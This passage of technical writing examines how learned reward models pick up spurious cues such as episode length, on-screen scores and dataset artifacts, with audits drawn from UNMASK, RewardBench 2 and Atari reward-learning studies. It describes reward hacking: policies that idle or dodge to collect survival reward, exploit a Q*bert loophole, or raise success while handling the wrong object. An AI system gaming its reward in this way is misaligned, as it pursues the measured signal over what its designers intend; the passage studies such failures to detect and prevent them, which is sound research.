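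In a simulator, where the true reward is known, it helps to repeat the calculation on pairs with nearly equal true returns. If a feature predicts the order only because better trajectories have more of it, its accuracy on these pairs should fall towards 50%, while a visible trace of the noise should still predict the order.

Neither of these tests shows that a reward model uses the cue. In Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment, RoBERTa mostly used the premise even though the hypothesis alone was often enough to predict the label.

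### Testing the trained reward model

The hard subset contains the held-out pairs that the cue-only ranker puts in the wrong order, and the easy subset contains the rest. The auditor measures the reward model's pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs it puts in the recorded order, separately on each subset. A reward model that copied the cue exactly would score 100% on the easy pairs and 0% on the hard ones.

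An audit needs two kinds of contrast pairs. In the first, the trajectories are equal in quality but differ in the cue, and the reward model should score them about equally. In the second, the trajectories have the same cue but differ in quality, and the model should score the better one higher. Both are needed because a model that gave every trajectory the same score would pass the first test, and one that used the cue alongside quality could pass the second.

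The auditor can generate such pairs in a simulator, and an editor can write them for text. On real robots it is often easier to search existing recordings, as Liang and colleagues did with robot video. One of their sets includes robots that wipe with an empty gripper or press a switch that does not flip, so the motion resembles a success but the effect is missing. Such cases are rare in ordinary recordings, so a random test sample would include few. For each comparison, the researchers specified only which execution should score higher, so the same pair can test both a model that outputs a probability of success and one that outputs a preference.

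### An invented audit

This example uses invented numbers to show how the tests work together. A dataset contains 1,000 pairs of trajectories of different lengths. The longer trajectory is truly better in 900 of them. The ordering rule gets 5% of pairs wrong, and its errors are unrelated to length.

| | Rule ranks the longer one higher (easy) | Rule ranks the shorter one higher (hard) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
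| Longer one truly better | 855 | 45, mislabelled | 900 |
| Shorter one truly better | 5, mislabelled | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The rule prefers the longer trajectory in 860 of 1,000 pairs, so a ranker that always picks the longer one scores 86%. A reward model trained on similar data scores 90%. It gets 844 of those 860 pairs right (98%) but only 56 of the other 140 (40%), which is worse than guessing. This suggests that it has mostly learned to prefer longer trajectories.

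But 45 of the 140 hard pairs are mislabeled. A perfect judge would disagree with the rule on all 45 and score 95 out of 140, or 68%. It would score over 99% on the easy pairs, so the gap would be about 32 points even if the judge ignored length.

The 40% also leaves the reward model's accuracy uncertain. On the 95 hard pairs where the shorter trajectory really was better, it could have been right anywhere from 12% to 59% of the time. The higher figure assumes that all 56 of its agreements with the rule were on these correctly labelled pairs. The lower figure assumes that 45 of the agreements were on the 45 mislabelled pairs, which leaves only 11 correct answers. Even 59% is far below the model's accuracy on the easy pairs, so it may still be relying on length, but the hard-subset score cannot show how much.

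The problem grows with the strength of the cue. If the longer trajectory is truly better in a share q of pairs, and the rule mislabels a share e independently of length, the mislabelled share of the hard subset is

qe / (qe + (1 − q)(1 − e)).

With e = 0.05, this is 32% for q = 0.90, 50% for q = 0.95 and 84% for q = 0.99. When the cue is very strong, most of the hard subset is the rule's mistakes, so a good reward model should score below 50% on it.

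Hard subsets of automatic rankings therefore need fresh labels from a source independent of the ordering rule. In a simulator, that source can be the true return. Elsewhere, people can judge the pairs without seeing the rule's order or the reward model's scores. A language model that favours longer answers would be a bad choice. The invented audit needs new labels for 140 pairs instead of 1,000, so the work is limited.

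Real errors may also depend on length. If all 50 of the rule's mistakes favoured the longer trajectory, the rule would rank the longer one higher in 950 pairs, and the length-only ranker would score 95%. The hard subset would shrink to 50 pairs, all correctly labelled. The 50 mislabelled pairs would be among the easy ones, where a reward model scores higher by repeating the rule's mistakes. The auditor should therefore also relabel a random sample of the easy pairs.

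### Pairs of equal quality

Fresh labels don't rule out another explanation, that the pairs in which the shorter trajectory is better might be harder to judge. Pairs of equal quality that differ only in length avoid this problem. For example, if waiting doesn't affect the quality of an attempt, the auditor can take 200 completed attempts and make a second version of each in which the robot stands still for a while after finishing. Neither version is better, so there is no difficult judgement to get wrong. The test also doesn't use the ordering rule, so the rule's mistakes cannot affect the result.

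A reward model that ignores length should give the two versions about the same score. If small random differences decide which version scores higher, the longer one should win in about 100 of the 200 pairs, and the count would lie between 86 and 114 in 95% of such tests. A count of 180 would show that the model rewards the extra length, and a count of 20 would show that the model penalises it.

The size of the difference matters as well as its direction. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score difference of 0.1 corresponds to a 52% preference for the higher-scoring trajectory, and a difference of 2 to 88%. A consistent difference of 0.1 would rarely change which of two recorded trajectories scores higher. It could still matter in policy training if the model adds a little reward for every idle step, because a policy that can wait indefinitely can collect that reward without limit.

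The result applies only to the kind of added length tested. A reward model might ignore idle time at the end of an attempt but favour slow movement or detours, so the auditor should lengthen trajectories in several ways. Edits can also introduce new cues, such as an unnatural freeze in the last frames. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier correction for text, by Reber and colleagues, that rewrites each answer twice. Both versions compared have then been through a rewriter, so traces of the rewriting should largely cancel out. An equivalent for trajectories would be to run both versions through the same editing software.

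### UNMASK: an automated search for cues

All of these tests start from a list of suspected cues. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated listing the cues for text classifiers and added a check on whether a trained model uses each one. Its main experiment used 5,000 training examples from MultiNLI and had the following steps.

1. Propose patterns. The language model GPT-4o read the examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggested up to five surface patterns per batch. It wrote each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. This produced 625 candidates.
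2. Clean the list. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that each line of code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. After the removal of duplicates, 172 patterns remained.
3. Test for association. A statistical test compared each pattern with each label, with a correction for the large number of comparisons. Patterns that passed had to pass again on held-out examples. The ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision went forward.
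4. Screen the trained model. For each pattern, the researchers took examples that contained it but had a different label from the one it usually predicts. They checked whether the model chose the usual label more often on these than on examples without the pattern.
5. Edit the pattern out. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The pattern's own code confirmed the removal, and Qwen3-32B judged the label without being told what it should be. A pattern counted as used if its removal lowered the model's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, with statistical significance.

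Running patterns written as code on a whole dataset takes little compute, and it is more reliable than asking a language model whether a pattern is present. Qwen3-32B's answers matched the code's results only 85% of the time on patterns that combined several conditions. Code can also express more than a word count can. In a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the ten words most strongly associated with the labels were all insults. UNMASK's ten patterns included terms for six of the eight demographic groups that the dataset's creators had marked, although it had no access to those marks.

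On MultiNLI, the ten patterns included known artifacts such as word overlap, negation and hypothesis length. The editing step confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, so the two models relied on different cues despite being trained on the same data, which testing the dataset alone could not have shown.

The tenth pattern, "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis, had the strongest association. Its odds ratio was 10, meaning that the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high with the pattern as without it. Neither model passed the threshold for using it, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model relies on it. The principle is right, but this pattern is weak evidence for it, because the test had only 27 edited examples and could easily have missed a real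 effect. The reported average drop in probability was 7.4 points, larger than for two of the patterns that the test confirmed for BERT.

A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits and found that six had not kept the correct label. When an example contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o tried to remove them together, so the measured drop can overstate the effect of any one pattern. In film reviews, words such as "superb" strongly predicted the label, but removing them barely changed the model's output. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the check correctly does not flag words that carry the meaning. But the edited reviews still had to express the same opinion, so the model could have relied on the removed word in the original review and on replacement words with the same information in the edited one.

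### What UNMASK found in RewardBench 2

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search, but not the model checks, on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing reward models. It has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. In five of them, each prompt has one chosen answer and three rejected ones, and the reward model must score the chosen answer highest. The baseline in these subsets is therefore 75% for a pattern that predicts rejection and 25% for one that predicts the chosen answer.

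| Subset | Pattern | Predicts | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | Answer has more than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 | 82% |
| Focus | Answer has more than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 | 81% |
| Safety | Prompt about personal information, answer with a refusal phrase | Chosen | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | Answer apologises | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% |
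| Factuality | Answer has section headers | Chosen | 2.8 | 47% |

These are patterns in the benchmark's answers, and how the benchmark was made explains several of them. *UNMASK* presents them as known biases of reward models, but the search did not use a reward model.

For the Focus subset, Malik and colleagues had a language model change each prompt slightly, then used answers to the changed prompts as the rejected, off-topic answers. They checked this method by hand, but did not check every answer. The label therefore depends on where an answer came from, as it does under an ordering rule, and chosen and rejected answers differ in length and formatting as well as relevance. Long answers were rejected 82% of the time, only seven points above the 75% baseline. Short length is the stronger cue, since the odds ratio implies that nearly 60% of answers with 300 words or fewer were chosen. The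 benchmark score can thus mislead in either direction, because a reward model's preference for short answers would raise it and a preference for long answers would lower it.

The Safety result largely reflects a real difference between correct and incorrect answers. Each prompt in that subset has one correct answer, which does not comply with the request, and three incorrect answers, which do. Refusing is therefore usually correct, so refusal phrases predict the label. Apologising is a better candidate for a spurious cue, since a refusal doesn't need an apology. The phrase in the Math subset may be a habit of one language model that often got the answer right, in which case it indicates which model wrote the solution rather than how good the solution is.

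In the subset for precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", none of 95 candidate patterns reached significance. Malik and colleagues took all four answers to each prompt from the same language model and used a program to check which followed the instruction. Using the same model removes differences in style between models, which may be why the search found nothing. But the subset has only 160 prompts, so the test could have missed weak cues, and Ravuru and Srivastava note that their patterns may not be able to express every cue.

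Some of the rejected answers in Factuality contain natural mistakes, and others come from models told to add subtle errors. Malik and colleagues found that reward models did worst when all the rejected answers were natural, which suggests that deliberate errors are easier to detect. The noise that a rule adds to make trajectories worse may also be easier to detect than natural errors.

### Editing answers to test a reward model

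He and colleagues add the causal check that the RewardBench 2 study lacked. They start with two answers to the same prompt that a reward model has already scored. A language model, the explainer, suggests behaviours that are more pronounced in the higher-scoring answer and might account for its score. A rewrite then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers then train the explainer to prefer explanations that passed to those that failed.

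They tested this on three reward models. Before the extra training, 25 to 40% of the explanations passed in both directions, depending on the reward model and the explainer. Afterwards, 38 to 48% passed. More than half of the plausible explanations from a trained explainer still failed, which is a good reason to test a language model's account of why a reward model prefers an answer before accepting it.

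Passing the test shows that a behaviour affects the score, but not that it is spurious. For example, adding a correct explanation to an answer should raise its score. He and colleagues need a separate step to pick out the behaviours that seem unrelated to quality, and this step requires the same judgement about the task that a human auditor must make.

### Cues that the tests miss

These tests can only examine cues that someone or something has already proposed. Feng and colleagues argue that no list of wrong ways to solve a task can be complete, because anyone who could write a complete list would already have a set of rules for solving the task. Researchers keep finding new cues. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for known biases towards length, overconfidence and agreement with the user. It also identified two new biases: sensitivity to an answer's position and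 to its resemblance to particular language models' writing styles.

Automated proposals add to the list but do not complete it. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated their search with a different language model, the new top ten lacked two of the patterns that compare the premise with the hypothesis. The method cannot find cues such as topic and general style, because a simple true-or-false expression cannot capture them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) needs no list, because it uses the reward model itself to steer a search for answers that the model scores wrongly. This finds failures directly, but someone still has to work out which feature they share.

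A cue made of several features can go undetected when each feature is tested separately, as with the paired code words in the artificial version of SNLI. For example, one camera might record a robot's good attempts in the morning and its bad ones in the evening, while a second camera does the reverse. A cue-only ranker would find this cue if it received both the camera and the time of day and could combine them. Adding more features is not a general solution, because a ranker with enough information about trajectories can begin to rank them by quality, and its success is then no longer evidence of a spurious cue.

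Some cues, like the feeding robot's signed distance, cause no harm until a policy optimises the reward. A contrast pair would expose that error only if someone thought to include a trajectory that carries the spoon past the patient's mouth. The auditor can instead train a policy on the reward, collect its trajectories and have an independent judge compare them with the earlier ones. Comparing success rates alone is not enough. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment, CriticHack, in which optimising a policy against a fixed learned reward raised both the task success rate and the rate at which the robot handled the wrong object.

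## Episode length in Atari games

Atari games are convenient for studying one such cue, the length of an episode (one complete game), because the emulator records both the number of steps and the true score. In many of these games, better players also last longer, so a reward model trained on ranked episodes can learn to reward survival, whether or not the player scores.

### How a small reward per step adds up

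Suppose a policy earns an average learned reward of m per step over a game of T steps. Its return is mT. If the averages are positive, policy 1 gets a higher return than policy 2 whenever

T₁/T₂ > m₂/m₁.

A policy that earns a tenth as much reward per step as another still earns a higher total if its games last more than ten times as long. If the average reward per step is negative, longer games lower the total, so a policy can limit its loss by ending the game early.

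Reinforcement learning algorithms usually weaken this effect by discounting, which multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of c at every step forever is worth c/(1 − γ) = 100c. Extending a game from 1,000 to 100,000 steps then adds almost nothing to its value at the start, but the policy still gains by avoiding death in the next hundred steps or so. The T-REX ranking loss sums rewards without discounting, so it does not weaken the effect of length.

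### The live-long baseline

To check whether D-REX had learned only a survival bonus, Brown and colleagues trained policies in the same way on a reward of +1 per step. This "live-long" baseline uses no demonstrations and no reward model. The table gives true game scores.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 |
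| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

On Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, the baseline beat the best demonstration and reached about three-quarters of D-REX's score. Beating the demonstrator in these games is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned what the demonstrator was trying to do. The evidence from Q*bert is even weaker, because D-REX's policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. On Space Invaders, the baseline beat the average demonstration but not the best one. On Pong, it beat D-REX, though both did much worse than the average demonstration.

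The baseline failed completely on Enduro, a car race, and Seaquest, a submarine game. Brown and colleagues attribute the failures to a player being able to make an episode arbitrarily long by doing nothing. Their later measurements fit this explanation for Seaquest but not for Enduro, where an idle car's game ended after 3,322 steps. Two weak policies, with average scores of 7 and 26, lasted almost exactly as long, and a policy that scored 145 lasted only about 70 steps longer. A survival bonus probably failed on Enduro because a beginner earned the same total however it drove, so it had nothing to learn from.

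The results for these two games rule out the possibility that D-REX's reward is just a constant bonus per step. The reward could still include such a bonus alongside something more useful, and it is unclear how much of the score on the other five games comes from that bonus. A better control would keep D-REX's learned reward but make every episode the same number of steps.

Each D-REX score is also the best of three training runs, chosen by true score, which requires access to the true reward. The live-long policies had the same setup, so comparing D-REX with them is fairer than comparing it with the demonstrations. But D-REX's lead over the live-long policy on Beam Rider, about 1,640 points, is smaller than the standard deviation of its own scores there (2,222).

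### A policy that does nothing

Bayesian REX, a later method by Brown and colleagues, let researchers examine the learned reward more directly. It uses the same 12 demonstrations per game as T-REX, ranked by true score, with the score and the number of lives hidden on the screen. A network reduces each screen to 64 numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The method samples 200,000 sets of weights that are plausible given the ranking, rather than finding a single best set. Each set predicts a return for any policy being evaluated. The researchers report the mean of these predictions and use the 5th percentile as a lower bound.

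The researchers evaluated four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the true score. The predictions for Beam Rider ranked these correctly. But they noticed that longer games also had higher true scores, so they added a policy that never acts. It scored nothing and survived until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps. The table compares such idle policies with D in all five games. The rewards per step are the mean predictions divided by the average game length.

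| Game | Steps, D | Steps, idle | Predicted return, D | Predicted return, idle | Reward per step, D | Reward per step, idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,965 | 99,994 | 57.6 | 102.5 | 0.0194 | 0.0010 |
| Breakout | 1,021 | 7,000 | 13.9 | 41.2 | 0.0136 | 0.0059 |
| Seaquest | 2,265 | 99,994 | 55.8 | 2,471.6 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 |
| Enduro | 3,888 | 3,322 | 526.2 | 245.9 | 0.135 | 0.074 |
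| Space Invaders | 848 | 504 | 150.5 | 18.8 | 0.177 | 0.037 |

The idle policy's predicted return was higher than D's in exactly the three games where it lasted longer. On Beam Rider, the idle policy earned one-nineteenth as much predicted reward per step as D, but its game was 34 times as long. At that rate, it would have ranked below D if the emulator had stopped the game before about 56,000 steps. The Seaquest reward was worse, because doing nothing earned as much per step as good play. All four real policies earned between 0.022 and 0.025 per step on Seaquest, so their predicted returns depended almost entirely on episode length.

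The ranking of the demonstrations was correct, so wrong labels cannot explain these results. The demonstrations included no long games with low scores, and the ranking gave no way to tell playing well from lasting a long time.

Policies trained on such rewards did learn to survive without scoring, although idling earns so little per step on Beam Rider that training with discounting might not favor it. Brown and colleagues describe a Beam Rider policy, trained on an earlier version of their reward, that repeatedly pressed left and right to stay between two of the enemies' firing lanes. It survived for a very long time but averaged 2.2 points in its first 2,000 steps, compared with 2,135 for a policy trained on the true score.

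An earlier report on the method, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), contains a less extreme case. Its Beam Rider policy, trained on the average of the sampled rewards, lasted 8,228 steps and scored 879, while policy D lasted 2,963 steps and scored 2,619. The trained policy still had the higher predicted return, at 97.4 compared with 20.7 for D.

### The lower bound and the added rankings

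On Beam Rider, the idle policy could be identified by its lower bound of −1,557.1, compared with 31.5 for D and 7.9 for A, the weakest of the real policies. Per step, the idle policy's lower bound was −0.016 and its mean was +0.001. The demonstrations hardly constrained the reward for idling, so some of the sampled rewards were slightly positive and others slightly negative, and the differences added up over a game of almost 100,000 steps.

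The bound therefore measures how uncertain the prediction is, not whether a policy is bad. On Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, the idle policy never launched the ball. Its bound was 1.0, low but still above A's 0.5. The best player, a policy trained on the most probable sampled reward, scored 401 but had the lowest bound, −370.2. Brown and colleagues suggest that this policy looked risky because no demonstration had scored more than 32, so none had reached the upper rows of bricks. The bound also failed to identify two bad policies, the idle policy on Seaquest (842.5, against 25.3 for D) and Brown and Niekum's long-lived policy on Beam Rider (61.2, against 9.6 for D).

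Adding more rankings worked better. For Breakout, the researchers added one game by the best player, ranked above the 12 demonstrations, and one idle game, ranked below them, and then sampled the weights again.

| Breakout policy | True score | Predicted return before | Lower bound before | Predicted return after | Lower bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
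| Best player | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Idle | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

On Seaquest, adding one 3,000-step idle segment, ranked last, reduced the idle policy's predicted return from 2,471.6 to −321.7. Both repairs needed someone to think of the idle policy, run it and rank it. They show that the features could represent the difference between idling and playing, but that the original demonstrations provided no training signal for using it.

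### Where a length bonus comes from

The ranking itself is one source of a length bonus. Adding a constant c to the reward of every state changes the score difference between trajectories B and A by c(T_B − T_A), where T_A and T_B are their lengths. If longer trajectories usually rank higher, a positive c improves the fit, so training will produce one. If the two trajectories are equally long, the change is zero and the ranking gives no information about c, whose value then depends on incidental factors such as the network's initial weights. Comparing snippets of equal length therefore removes the evidence for a length bonus but doesn't set the bonus to zero.

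The results of two other methods that Brown and colleagues tested on the same demonstrations fit this account. One method used a network trained on complete games, with some of its final connections switched off at random to produce a range of predictions. It predicted a return of 16,211 for the idle policy on Seaquest, against 280 for D. The other used a group of five T-REX networks trained on snippets. They predicted a return of −19,818 relative to A for the idle policy, which seems right, but they also ranked B, C and D below A, although these policies scored more than twice as much as A and lasted twice as long. The networks seem to have ended up with a negative constant, which penalizes length. The two methods differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled comparison.

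To make policy training work, Bayesian REX also rejected any weights that gave the worst demonstration a negative return, which pushed rewards towards positive values. The researchers describe this as a shift that leaves the fit to the rankings unchanged. That is true if the shift adds a constant to every trajectory's return, but raising the reward of every state favours the longer trajectory in each pair.

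A second source is how the reward is processed before policy training. D-REX and T-REX pass each state's learned reward x through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. This keeps the scale manageable but makes every reward positive. For example, suppose idling has a learned reward of −3 per step, and a risky move leads to three steps at +3 and then death. With γ = 0.99, idling forever has a discounted return of −300 and the risky move about +9. After the sigmoid, the per-step rewards are 0.047 and 0.953, so idling returns 4.7 and the risky move 2.8. Idling is now the better choice, although the reward model is the same. Bayesian REX did not use the sigmoid and still overrated idle policies, so the sigmoid can add to the problem but is not necessary for it.

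The third source is the way episodes end. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied it in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* for adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier learns to tell an expert's actions from the policy's and the policy is rewarded for resembling the expert. If D is the classifier's probability that an action is the expert's, one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. The software implicitly assigns a reward of zero after an episode ends. The first formula therefore encourages a policy to keep the episode going, and the second encourages it to finish early, regardless of what the expert did.

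Their example has two states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The trained classifier gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the move to the goal, and D near 0 for the move back, which the expert never makes. With natural logarithms and γ = 0.99, the expert's return is 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The detour's return is 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44. The policy earns more by looping back, even though the classifier has made no mistake.

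Kostrikov and colleagues also fixed an untrained classifier at D = 1/2 everywhere, which produces the same positive reward at every step, as the live-long baseline does. On Hopper, where the episode ends when the robot falls, the resulting policy scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. D-REX's demonstrations on Hopper averaged 1,029 and its policy reached 2,072. The training procedures differ, but a constant reward may account for a good part of D-REX's score. Brown and colleagues ran their live-long baseline only on Atari, not on Hopper. HalfCheetah episodes always have the same length, so D-REX's improvement there, from 188 to 973, cannot come from surviving longer.

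### Learning a reward for the end of an episode

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* addresses this by adding an "absorbing" state, which the trajectory enters after its last step and never leaves. The classifier learns a reward for this state too. If the expert finishes quickly, absorbing states are common in the expert's data and finishing is rewarded. If the expert never falls, they appear only in the policy's data and falling is penalized. In two simulated tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the always-positive reward failed even with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method soon learned to imitate them. According to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), the correction has practical drawbacks because it turns a task with an end into one that never ends and needs extra code to add the absorbing states.

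Adding absorbing states also leaves a cue in place. The developers of imitation, a software library for learning rewards and policies from people, warn that the rule for ending an episode already contains information about the task. In CartPole, the episode ends when a pole falls over, and in MountainCar it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. An algorithm can solve either task by learning only whether the reward per step is positive or negative. Learning a reward for the absorbing state lets every algorithm use this information equally well, but does not remove it. Similarly, if the auditor padded short games in a ranked set until all games were equally long, a reward model could still rank them by counting the padding.

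The library's developers therefore recommend fixed-length episodes for testing such algorithms. By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to learn a reward from preferences in a task whose episodes vary in length. The developers allow an exception, provided researchers disclose it, when the condition that ends an episode is trivial and the task is hard, as when a robot must solve a Rubik's cube without falling over.

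### No-op demonstrations and random crops

D-REX has two defences against a length bonus. The first is the set of bottom-ranked recordings of an idle agent, which Brown and colleagues call no-op demonstrations. They added four per game, each 500 steps long. They acknowledge that this puts some knowledge of the task into the reward, and that doing nothing might be the best choice in very dangerous situations. The recordings also complicate the comparison with the live-long baseline, because D-REX's success on Seaquest could be due as much to these four hand-ranked recordings as to the noise ranking, and the two effects cannot be separated using the published scores. The recordings also do not directly cover a player that moves about without achieving anything, like the Beam Rider policy that dodged left and right.

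The second defence is cropping, which D-REX used for Atari by training on 40,000 pairs of randomly cropped snippets, each 50 to 200 frames long, and keeping every fourth observation. A snippet's length then depends little on the length of the game it came from. If the two snippets in a pair vary in length at random, cropping can even correct the constant c. A network that gave every state the same positive reward would always rank the longer snippet higher and would be wrong half the time, so training would push the average reward towards zero. But the sigmoid turns a reward of zero into 0.5 per step, so the policy would still receive a survival bonus.

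Cropping also discards information that matters in some games. In the T-REX experiments, Brown and colleagues found that an agent scored no points in Enduro when its reward was trained on short snippets, so they trained the reward on complete games, sampled at a lower rate.

D-REX also keeps T-REX's rule that the better game's snippet never starts before the worse one's. Without this rule, ranking snippets by game could label a good Breakout player's opening screen as better than a poor player's late screen, which may have fewer bricks left. But the rule also means that a ranker that always picks the later snippet is right on every pair whose start times differ.

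A reward model scores each snippet separately, so start time is a weaker cue for the model than for a ranker that compares two snippets. Suppose both games have the same length, the worse snippet starts at a random point, and the better one starts at a random point after that. On average the worse snippet starts halfway through the game and the better one three-quarters of the way through. For a snippet that starts at a fraction t of the game, the probability that it is the better one of its pair is

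−ln(1 − t) / (1 − ln(1 − t)).

This is about 10% at t = 0.1, 41% at t = 0.5 and 70% at t = 0.9. To use this cue, the network must estimate the elapsed time from the screen. Brown and colleagues noticed that several of the features Bayesian REX learned for Breakout seemed to measure elapsed time. This is not surprising, because the features were trained partly to predict the number of steps between two screens.

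A reward that rises with time makes the length problem worse. If the reward at step t is a + bt, the return over T steps is roughly aT + bT²/2, so doubling the length quadruples the second term. Results from Space Invaders suggest a similar effect. One of the researchers recorded games in different styles, and Bayesian REX predicted their returns for the complete games and then for only the first 600 steps.

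| Style of play | True score | Steps | Predicted return, complete game | Predicted return, first 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 515 | 1,225 | 198.3 | 47.8 |
| Shoots only two columns of aliens | 315 | 728 | 56.2 | 34.6 |
| Fires without moving | 210 | 638 | 44.3 | 40.9 |
| Hides behind a barrier | 0 | 938 | 83.0 | 32.4 |
| Dodges and misses on purpose | 0 | 867 | 66.0 | 30.0 |

Over complete games, hiding had a higher predicted return than two styles that scored hundreds of points. At equal length, the three highest-scoring styles had the highest predicted returns. Subtracting the last column from the one before it shows that the hiding player's predicted reward averaged 0.054 per step in the first 600 steps and 0.150 afterwards, although the player never scored. The aliens move steadily down the screen, so their position indicates how much time has passed. The crop rule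 may not be the only cause, because Bayesian REX used it to train the features but fitted the final weights to complete games.

Equal episode length did not correct every ranking. Over the first 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, the predictions correctly ranked the left-and-right policy last. But they ranked a policy trained on Bayesian REX's own reward (68.1) above the policy trained on the true score (36.7), although their true scores were 649 and 2,135, respectively.

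### When survival is part of quality

A longer episode can be better or worse, depending on how it ends and what the player has to do to prolong it. The usual reward for Hopper includes a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, so removing all effect of length would remove part of the task. For the robot arm that has to reach a block quickly, a longer episode is worse. In Space Invaders, an idle player dies early, so survival takes some skill, which is probably why the live-long policy did better there than the average demonstration.

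In Pong, longer matches tend to mean better play among players who lose, but not among players good enough to win. A match ends when one side has 21 points, so a weak player's longest matches are its closest ones, while a strong player wins quickly. The demonstrations for T-REX all came from losing players, the best of whom lost by 6 points, so length was a reasonable sign of quality among them. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward favoured long matches without a clear winner.

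Even where survival helps, the reward may not need a separate term for it. If points come only from hitting aliens, a player that dies loses the points it could have scored later, so a reward for hits already makes survival worthwhile. Adding a bonus for each step counts that benefit twice and also rewards players for hiding. An explicit bonus makes more sense when staying alive, upright or undamaged is a goal in itself.

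Designers can also build survival into the return instead of the reward. *Stochastic Decision Horizon Control* (2026) does this for control tasks with safety constraints, such as reaching a goal while avoiding hazards. After each action, the task continues with probability α, which is lower if the action violates a constraint. The method multiplies both the reward and the discount factor by α. An action with α = 0.9 reduces a discount factor of 0.99 to 0.891. If every later action had the same α, the future would be worth about 9 steps of reward instead of 100. This discourages violations only if future rewards are positive, because cutting off negative rewards increases the return. A designer who applied the method to a reward learned from equal-length snippets would therefore first have to choose the reward's zero point.

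## On-screen scores and irrelevant visual detail

Unlike game length, some spurious cues are visible in a single frame. An Atari screen displays the score, so a reward model that receives pixels could rank games by the digits and ignore the gameplay. D-REX ranks rollouts by noise level rather than score, but less noisy rollouts usually score higher, so the displayed score would still help predict the order.

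The score display is a spurious cue because painting different digits on a frame does not change how well anyone has played. It is an unusual one because, in the original game, a policy can change the digits only by scoring. A reward model that relied on them could therefore train a decent player without having learned anything else about the game, but it would fail in a version with no display. It would also reward the same points repeatedly. If each frame's reward equals the displayed total, a player who scores 10 points and then idles for 100 frames receives a total reward of 1,000 over those idle frames.

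### What the masks covered

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced the score with a black background in all seven of its Atari games, because a network could in theory use the score to infer the reward trivially. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) did the same. In T-REX and D-REX, Brown and colleagues covered more of the screen to keep the network from looking only at the score and recognising, for instance, how many digits it had.

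| Covered item | Game | Relation to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Score | All | Running total of the true reward |
| Lives left | All | Real state, but the count also falls as a game goes on |
| Sector number, enemy ships left | Beam Rider | Record of progress, close to the score |
| Race position (lower half of the dashboard) | Enduro | Nearly the score, since points come from overtaking |
| Oxygen meter, divers found | Seaquest | Real state that affects what the player should do next |
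| Power level, inventory | Hero | Real state, as in Seaquest |

The D-REX paper describes all of these as reward-related, but they are not all spurious. A submarine that runs out of oxygen loses a life, so a screen with a full oxygen meter is better than an otherwise identical one with an empty meter. The reward model cannot learn this difference if the meter is covered. The policy can still use the meter to decide when to surface if the researchers leave it visible to the policy.

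Masks also leave equivalent information on the screen. In Breakout, the gaps in the wall show roughly how many points the player has scored. In Enduro, the upper half of the dashboard stayed visible, and T-REX's learned reward was sensitive to the odometer and D-REX's to the speedometer. An odometer never runs backwards, so it partly measures elapsed time. The 2017 study had blanked out Enduro's speedometer as well as the score.

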